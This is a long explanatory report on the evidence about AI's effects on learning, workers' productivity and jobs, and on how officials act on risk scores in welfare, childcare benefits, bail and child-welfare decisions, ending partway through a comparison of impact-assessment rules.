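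Comparing test scores before and after the bans would reveal little. *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future* (Ross, 2026) points out that pupils can still use AI at home. Suppose New York's ban cut the share of pupils who use AI for schoolwork from 60 to 50 percent, and each user had been losing 0.19 SD, as in Turkey. Average scores would rise by only 0.019 SD (0.10 × 0.19), which is too little to distinguish from the usual changes from year to year. Comparing the two districts with others would help only a little, because a new curriculum or budget cut in either district could have a larger effect than the ban.

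Evaluators could instead compare changes in New York's eighth grade, where the ban applies, with changes in ninth grade, which would account for events that affect the whole city. However, New York introduced screen-time limits for younger pupils at the same time, including 45 minutes a day in middle school, according to Taitt's *No AI until high school*, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of both policies. The ALEKS method could help separate the two effects, because screen-time limits should affect results on text and graph problems about equally. If pupils improved only on text problems in supervised tests, the ban would be the more likely cause.

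The best opportunity to measure AI's effect on learning will come if the districts lift the bans. They could restore access in randomly chosen schools first and test pupils in all the schools beforehand and a year later, without letting them use AI during the tests. Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD would require about 62 schools in each group, with 100 pupils tested per school and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.03. New York could start sooner by using a lottery to choose which schools run the AI pilots it is allowing. It would also have to decide what counts as success. Mills Rodrigo reports that a coalition of teachers, parents and students has criticised the city's policy for lacking metrics to evaluate AI tools.

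## What does AI change for workers, firms and jobs?

AI has made many workers faster at particular tasks, but studies have found little effect on average pay or total employment so far. Young Americans may be an exception. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen since late 2022, though nobody has established how much of the fall AI caused.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the gap between faster tasks and the wider economy. Suppose AI lets an employee produce 15 percent more per hour on tasks that fill a fifth of their working time. If they divide their time as before, and an hour of each kind of work is worth the same, their total output rises from 1 to:

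0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.15 = 1.03

Output per hour therefore rises by about 3 percent at most if nothing else changes. If the employer doesn't need more of those tasks, the employee saves about an hour in a 40-hour week (8 − 8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.04), and the gain depends on how the employee uses that hour.

### Customer support agents with a chat assistant

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents working for a large software firm. An assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. The firm introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. This comparison assumes that the two groups' outcomes would have followed parallel trends without the assistant.

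Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. They finished chats sooner, handled more at once and resolved a slightly larger share of them. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 percent, and agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The best agents became slightly faster, but their conversations got slightly worse. A firm staffed mostly by experts should therefore expect a gain much smaller than 15 percent.

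The agents also seem to have learned from the tool. During software outages they still did better than before they had it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. (The Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI may instead have lost skill.) Customers were more polite to agents with the assistant, and fewer new agents quit.

The study doesn't show what happened to jobs, because the researchers had no data on wages, total demand for labour or the skills of new recruits. With 15 percent more issues resolved per hour, the firm could resolve the same number in 13 percent fewer hours (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15). It could also answer customers sooner or take on more of them.

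A shorter chat is less useful if the customer has to contact support again. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but did not detect a fall in repeat contacts. The tool may also have disrupted the work of the best agents.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

Workers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5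 or 3.7 Sonnet. They logged how long each task took, and most recorded their screens.

| | Time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken 48. Some found working with AI less tiring, which may be why it felt faster. In the recordings, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

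The choice of measure also matters. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. A firm that measured productivity by lines of code would have recorded a large gain.

These developers were hard to help because they knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Only 44 percent had used Cursor before, but the slowdown was similar for those who had. By contrast, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a trial with 96 Google engineers that AI cut the time for a complex task by about 21 percent, with a wide confidence interval. That trial was a lab study, so the engineers were not working on their own tasks.

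### Why newer coding tools are harder to test

Developers have since moved to AI agents that can carry out whole tasks, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment, which covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

| Developers | Time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
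| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

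Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 5 percent of the time on eight of them and 60 percent on the other two. If the developer keeps those two out of the experiment, the measured saving is 5 percent, although the saving across all ten tasks would be 16 percent.

Agents also make the time spent on a task harder to measure, because developers can work on something else while an agent runs. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The 19 percent slowdown is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of current tools. The gap between developers' perceived and measured speed is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

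Self-reported gains have become very large. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but that it raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. The two answers are compatible. Someone who works three times as fast on half of their work, and no faster on the rest, gets through the whole of it 1.5 times as fast:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 3) = 1.5

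METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

Activity records don't rely on people's memories, but they have other problems. A METR (2026) analysis estimated time savings from Claude Code transcripts, but it covered only seven staff in one month and left out other AI tools. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that the time it would take to reproduce an agent's output by hand overstates the gain, because engineers without AI would build less or build something different. For example, if an agent takes ten minutes to write a test program that nobody would have spent a day writing, the firm gains the program but doesn't save a day of work.

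### The work that AI adds

AI can save time on one task but add work elsewhere in the firm. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed most useful, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Even where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, 12 percent of users said the tools had given them extra work. Some were doing more of the same tasks, and about 8 percent of users had entirely new ones. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided them or trained staff to use them, about 17 percent of users had new tasks.

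Many of these tasks exist only because of the AI. Of the new AI-related tasks, 35 percent involve checking the quality of its output or making sure that people use it ethically and legally, and another 26 percent involve fitting the tools into existing work. Some of the extra work falls on people who don't use chatbots, so a survey of users alone would have missed it. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it.

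Work may also have become more intense. Of the users who saved time, 85 percent spent some of it on other job tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks. Officially recorded hours did not change, but they do not measure how hard people worked or include unrecorded overtime.

A firm can estimate the net effect by following a piece of work to its end. Suppose AI saves an analyst 30 minutes on each of ten reports. A colleague spends ten extra minutes checking each one, and one report needs two hours of rework:

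10 × 30 − 10 × 10 − 120 = 80 minutes saved

The analyst would truthfully report saving five hours, but the firm would have saved less than an hour and a half. These numbers are invented. Field studies that measure rework across a whole firm are much rarer than studies of individual speed.

Surveys of employers cannot fill that gap, because they record opinions. In a 2023 OECD survey cited by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 57 percent of employers in finance and 63 percent in manufacturing said AI had improved productivity. A 2026 survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, found widespread use of generative AI but little perceived effect on productivity or employment. Managers can easily misjudge AI's effect on a whole department, since even experienced developers can misjudge their own speed by almost 40 percentage points.

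Firms may also gain little until they reorganise how people work together. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), an experiment that offered Microsoft's Copilot assistant to randomly chosen workers, found that they mostly used it for tasks that did not require coordination with others.

### Danish workers' pay and hours

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records of pay, hours and occupations up to December 2024. They used difference-in-differences to compare workers who used chatbots with workers in the same occupations who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not.

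Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than non-users whose employers did not. Without earnings data from before chatbots existed, this gap could be mistaken for an effect of chatbots, but these users already earned more then, and the gap did not grow after ChatGPT's release. The estimates rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 2 percent, both overall and among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day.

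Users changed occupation more often, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. Too few people switched to affect the average. AI may have helped them get better jobs, but people who have just started a new job may also find a chatbot especially useful.

The design's main weakness is that it cannot detect changes in pay or hiring that AI causes equally for users and non-users, because subtracting one group from the other cancels them out. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept". For example, employers with and without AI might all hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to do juniors' work. Humlum and Vestergaard offer several reasons to think such effects are small. The 11 occupations consistently accounted for 20 percent of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had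 not affected their pay. This evidence is more reassuring about pay than about hiring, because someone who never got a job in these occupations could not be in the survey.

### Young Americans in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over or help with their tasks, then divided them into five groups.

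Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 − 1 ≈ −0.19

The same shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. It came from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving or losing their jobs, and basic pay changed little. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, which makes a general decline in those occupations a less likely cause. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, so the records show no sign of widespread job losses.

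Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these results are descriptive, not estimates of what AI caused. They tested several other explanations by comparing the most exposed group of occupations with the least exposed. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Also accounting for | Young people's employment growth, most against least exposed | Approximate 95 percent interval |
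|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points lower | 11 to 25 lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower | 10 to 26 lower |
| Remote work | 15 points lower | 6 to 24 lower |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points lower | 20 lower to 1 higher |
| All three | 8 points lower | 19 lower to 3 higher |

Education is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, so the gap may partly reflect a weaker market for graduates or the pandemic's effects on their schooling. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, so education is unlikely to explain all of it.

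Another doubt is that the fall began before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had boomed relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, and was already falling back. But it had returned to roughly its 2018–2019 position by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years, so a return to normal cannot explain the later fall.

The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, and did not follow the same pattern in occupations where people mostly work alongside it. This fits an effect of AI better than an effect of interest rates, but it is only a correlation.

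The gap may not be as large nationwide. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2 points in a large government survey, where it could have been due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. Revisions to the survey's population weights may explain some of the difference. ADP's sample also contains few very small firms, so some young people may have found jobs at employers it does not cover.

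### Can both studies be right?

| | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Users and adopting workplaces against others in the same occupations | More exposed occupations against less exposed ones |
| Latest data | December 2024 | June 2026 |
| Result | No change in pay or hours above 2% | Young people's employment 19% behind in exposed occupations |
| Main risk | Missing effects that reach everyone | Blaming AI for other changes in the same occupations |

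The two findings are compatible. Humlum and Vestergaard also found fewer early-career jobs in several exposed Danish occupations, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. AI reduced the share of early-career workers at those workplaces by at most a third of a percentage point. Those workplaces make up 43 percent of all workplaces, so this effect lowered the overall share by at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). The overall share fell by about 0.6 points, so chatbot adoption explains less than a quarter of the decline.

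Something other than AI may have caused the rest, or employers may have stopped hiring juniors in anticipation of AI. The Danish study cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also ended before AI agents came into wide use, while the American gap kept growing.

The American researchers cannot repeat the Danish test because ADP hides employers' identities. They found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states that use Claude most. This suggests AI may have contributed, but those states differ in many other ways. A better test would be to track hiring at individual American firms, using records of when each one adopted AI. This could show whether adopters cut junior jobs first, although it would still miss cuts that all firms made in anticipation of AI.

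### From firms to the national economy

National statistics are even harder to interpret. The 11 Danish occupations account for 20 percent of the country's working hours. If every worker in them became 3 percent more productive, and an hour of work were worth the same in every occupation, national output per hour would rise by 0.6 percent (0.20 × 3%). Spread over two years, that is 0.3 percentage points a year, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide. A rise of that size could also occur without AI, for example if firms bought other equipment or low-productivity businesses closed.

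The labour share, the part of national income that goes to employees, has the same problem. If employees receive 60 percent of income, and output per hour rises by 3 percent while hourly pay stays the same, their share falls to about 58 percent (60 ÷ 1.03). AI could cause this by raising output without raising pay. But the share would also fall if profits rose for another reason, or if industries that employ few people grew faster than the rest. A national trend in either figure is therefore weak evidence about AI unless researchers also show that the trend is strongest in the firms and industries that use AI most.

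## What happens when agencies, courts and lenders act on predictions about people?

The results depend at least as much on what officials do with a prediction as on how accurate it is. In a randomised trial of pretrial risk scores in Wisconsin, court officials agreed with the recommendations slightly more often when they could see them, but crime, missed court dates and time in jail did not change. In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, officials used a discriminatory risk model to help choose whom to investigate. The investigations led to ruinous debts because the law was interpreted harshly and officials would not explain themselves.

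People who apply for benefits or are arrested do not choose to be scored and cannot take their case elsewhere. A false alert on the surgical wards takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time, but a false fraud alert can lead to a demand for bank statements, a home visit and weeks without money. These errors may harm some groups more than others. Whether anyone corrects them depends on the official who reads the score and on the appeals process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system, notes that independent evaluations of such systems in real use are still rare.

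### Why most flagged people can be innocent

Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. A tool catches 80 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others:

fraudulent claims flagged = 1,000 × 0.80 = 800

honest claims flagged = 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950

share of flagged claims that are honest = 4,950 ÷ 5,750 ≈ 86%

The tool is still informative, because a flagged claim is about 14 times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim picked at random. But an official who treated a flag as proof of fraud would be wrong six times out of seven.

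The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. If half of the claims were fraudulent, the same tool would flag 40,000 fraudulent claims and 2,500 honest ones, so only 6 percent of flagged claims would be honest. Past investigations mostly concern people who already looked suspicious, so testing a tool on those cases can make it seem much more reliable than it will be on ordinary applications.

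If investigators clear 95 percent of the 4,950 honest claimants, about 250 people wrongly lose money. If they clear only half, about 2,475 do.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

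The safeguards were extensive. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and staff could see how each one affected the score. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee had to confirm that a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. The city also carried out data protection and human rights assessments and consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, then called for an end to the project. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

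Before relying on the model, the city tested it for bias. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the results and analysed them in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Its figures for the first version show how much depends on the definition of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
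| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. Both can happen because, in these data, about 60 percent of non-Dutch applications merited investigation, compared with 47 percent of Dutch ones. City staff labelled the applications, and their judgements may have been biased. When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model cannot be fair by every measure. The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of unjustified investigations.

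The city then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. To correct this, the developers gave more weight in training to past non-Western applicants whose applications had been in order and to Western applicants whose applications had not, and less weight to the rest. The gap almost disappeared, but the correction made the model less fair to parents.

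Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers. They wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

### What changed in live use

In 2023, Amsterdam used Smart Check, a model that flags welfare applications for investigation, on nearly 1,600 new applications over a few months. The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and about the same share of its flags were correct. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch applicants.

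The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and 10 percent of the men were wrongly flagged, a 22 percent higher rate for women would be 12.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference would run from 0.9 points lower for women to 5.3 points higher. A pilot of this size was weak evidence that the model was unfair to women, though it could not establish that the model was fair.

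The pilot's design also made it harder to compare Smart Check with caseworkers. Smart Check replaced their first screening, so the city could compare it only with their earlier work. Randomly assigning applications to the model or a caseworker would have avoided this problem.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, although the developers had wanted another 12 months. He later said he would have found a heavily biased model very difficult to justify. A summary on openresearch.amsterdam describes the pilot's results as positive and attributes the decision to the city council's concerns. That account is hard to reconcile with the data the city released.

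The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Stopping the project was defensible, since the model had not delivered what the city wanted. But applicants went back to caseworkers whose own bias the city had measured and not corrected. As of June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

### From a risk score to a family's debt

Amsterdam was trying to avoid a repeat of the childcare-benefits affair, in which the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

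In the Netherlands, a model scored parents' benefit applications for risk, and officials checked some applications because they had the highest scores. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk, and called this discriminatory. When officials checked an application, they asked the parents for more evidence that they were entitled to the money. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer, which made it almost impossible to fix the problem.

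The next step turned small problems into large debts. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid all of it, the authorities reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000 and the benefit covered 90 percent, or €10,800. A parent could prove total payments of only €11,900:

proportionate repayment = 10,800 − 0.90 × 11,900 = €90

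all-or-nothing repayment = €10,800

The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Officials also classed many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from ordinary payment plans. The debts pushed some families into poverty.

The authorities also took more than 1,000 children of affected parents into care. Many of these families may have had difficulties besides their debts, so the debts were not necessarily the cause. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar unaffected ones and did not find that the affair had made child protection measures more likely. That result is an average, so debt could still have been decisive for a particular family.

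Nobody can divide the blame into percentages, but we can consider what would have happened if one part of the process had been different. Selecting parents by lottery would have removed the discrimination in the selection, but the selected parents would still have faced the same enormous debts. If officials had kept the model but made repayments proportionate, the parent in the example would have owed €90. The algorithm therefore mainly affected who was investigated, while the repayment rule and the officials determined how badly the investigation hurt them. Officials also selected some parents without the algorithm, by investigating whole groups who used the same childcare agency.

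The law only partly explains the repayments, since the court later allowed proportionate ones without waiting for a new statute. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee criticised the administration, parliament and the courts. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that the authorities had also used the risk-scoring model outside childcare, to flag suspicious addresses for neighbourhood fraud projects.

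### Bail hearings with and without a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return to court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a further formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The PSA is a simple points system, not a modern machine learning model.

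*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of pretrial risk scores in real hearings. Court staff gave the official the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only when the case number was even. Nobody could manipulate the case numbers, so the assignment was effectively random.

Scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) changed bail decisions a little. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an interim analysis of 1,891 cases. Officials' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70 percent of cases when they could not see it and 75.5 percent when they could. The overall rate of cash bail stayed at about 25 percent, although the PSA recommended it in more than a third of cases.

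The shift was clearer for people with high scores. In the final results (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*), people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime were released without bail in 45 percent of cases with the PSA and 58 percent without it. Yet 28 percent of all people in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly between the groups either.

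To judge the decisions themselves, evaluators need to count two kinds of error. An official may release someone who then commits a crime, or require bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, which is the selective labels problem again. Randomisation offers a way round it. Let h be the share of arrested people who would commit no new crime if released without bail:

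unnecessary bail = h − share released without bail who committed no new crime

On average, h is the same in both groups, so it cancels out when evaluators subtract one group from the other. The counts that Imai and colleagues first published are enough to do this:

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
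| Released without bail, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |

With the PSA, unnecessary bail was 0.7 percentage points less common, and releases followed by a crime were 1.1 points less common. The interval for the combined change is wide, from about 9 fewer errors per 100 cases to 6 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues' fuller 2025 analysis of slightly updated data also found no significant improvement.

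They then estimated what would have happened if the PSA had made every decision. The trial didn't test this, so the method gives only a range, but that range is enough to show that the PSA alone would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the officials did. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts, would have done so too. Neither was clearly better or worse than the officials at avoiding releases that led to new crimes.

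Whether the officials did better overall therefore depends on how much each error matters. For new crime, the data clearly favour them over the PSA only if one unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a crime. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive. Unlike the algorithms, officials also had the police account of the arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family. A newer model given the full case file might do better, but this trial cannot show whether it would.

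Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons why outcomes did not change. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested. If bail has so little effect, even perfect predictions could prevent little crime through it, though they could still spare people from paying bail unnecessarily.

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) identify a general weakness of risk scores, which predict what will happen if nobody intervenes but not whether intervening would help. Suppose Adam has a 60 percent chance of missing court with or without bail, while Ben has a 30 percent chance without bail and a 10 percent chance with it. A risk score ranks Adam higher, but bail makes a difference only for Ben. Their alternative score takes into account what would happen both with and without intervention.

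### When child-welfare workers override the score

Overriding a score can also reduce a racial disparity. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide whether to open an investigation. They see a score that predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) combined four years of these decisions with interviews.

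If the score alone had determined which cases were investigated, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Under the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers said they looked at the whole situation, including the specific allegation, and adjusted for what they thought were the algorithm's mistakes.

This does not show that the tool reduced disparities, because the comparison is with the algorithm alone, not with workers who had no tool. A smaller gap also does not prove that the decisions were better. Workers could have narrowed it by ignoring children in danger, which would have harmed those children, or by sparing families a pointless investigation, which would have helped those families. The score is an imperfect guide to which happened because it predicts both what parents do and what the authorities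 will do.

### Job interviews and car loans

The most informative recent experiment in hiring used AI to interview applicants but left the decisions to people. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned them to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every applicant.

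Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a human (9.7 against 8.7 percent), 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to be in it after a month. Those who started were therefore about as likely to still be there after a month either way (1.17 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 0.99). Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, but roughly half as many reported gender discrimination with the AI. When given the choice, 78 percent picked the AI.

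The gain for applicants as a whole may be smaller than the gain for those in the AI group. If the number of vacancies was fixed, some of the AI group's extra offers might otherwise have gone to applicants in the other group. The result also provides little evidence about software that rejects people without a recruiter's involvement, like the game-based screening that produced repeated rejections across employers.

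In *Rise of the Machines: The Impact of Automated Underwriting*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) used a randomised experiment at a car loan company to compare loans assessed by an algorithm with those assessed by employees. The algorithm's loans made 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. Its advantage was largest on risky and complicated loans.

Fewer defaults also help borrowers, who can lose the car and damage their credit record if they default. If 20 in 100 borrowers would otherwise default, a 6.8 percent reduction prevents between one and two of those defaults. Higher profit is not evidence that borrowers benefit, because a lender can also earn more by charging more. Default rates also leave out rejected applicants. To find out what happened to them, evaluators would need to follow all applicants and record who found a loan elsewhere, at what price, and who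 went without a car.

### Are people any better on their own?

Real officials can be inconsistent and biased, and their errors are harder to audit than a predictive system's because nobody writes down how they reached a decision. Critics of these systems sometimes compare them with an ideal official instead. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence on judges. In a study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones.

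Kleinberg and colleagues simulated decisions by a machine learning model and found that it could cut missed court dates and other offences by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more offences. Racial disparities could fall at the same time. These benefits are much larger than any observed in Dane County, but officials there received advice based on a simple score and disagreed with it in about a quarter of cases. The simulation assumed that judges would always follow a more sophisticated model.

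Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which a minority outperformed the algorithm when they overrode its advice, apparently because they made good use of details such as aggravating circumstances. Others gave too much weight to weak signs, such as an address in another state. Letting every judge override a score therefore allows both useful corrections and new mistakes. Both are hard to measure when the outcome is rearrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol, as in the policing feedback loops.

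A welfare office could compare its staff with a model more easily than a court could. The office could have both review the same applications. Investigators could then check the flagged applications and a random sample of the rest, without being told whether the staff or the model had flagged each one. The flagged applications would show how often the staff and the model wrongly flagged people, but the office would need the random sample to estimate how many errors each had missed.

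## Who has to assess impacts, and does it change anything?

Most legal duties to assess the impact of AI systems fall on public bodies. Canadian federal departments and American federal agencies already have such duties, but the main EU duty will not apply until December 2027. When the American deadline arrived in April 2026, agencies paused or retired some systems and relabelled others as lower-risk, which exempted those systems from the duty. There is hardly any evidence on whether people are better off when an organisation has assessed its system.

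An impact assessment is a documented review of a system's likely or actual effects on people. Most are largely forecasts, because organisations have to complete them before using the system.

### Four sets of rules

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets public benefits. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or assess risk for life and health insurance. A private employer outside these groups does not have to do an assessment when it uses AI to rank job applicants.

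The assessment has to describe how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it may affect, the specific risks of harm to them, how people will oversee it, and what happens if the harm occurs. The organisation sends the results to a national authority. Article 27 does not require it to consult the people affected or have an outsider check the work. The assessment also doesn't have to show that the system helps anyone.

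The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that a federal department uses to make an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. Departments fill in a scored questionnaire, the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, when they begin designing a system and again before launch. They must publish the final results.

In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) set the rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. An agency has to state the expected benefit compared with its existing process, describe the data and the possible harm to privacy and civil rights, and give the costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who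 did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Of the three sets of binding rules, this one comes closest to requiring an assessment of how outcomes differ from what would have happened without the system.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, offers voluntary guidance on carrying out and documenting AI impact assessments. A contract or law could make it binding.

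| | Who must assess | When | What the public can see | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Before first use | Article 27 itself requires no publication | Not until December 2027 |
| Canada | Federal departments | At the start of design and before launch | The final results | Yes |
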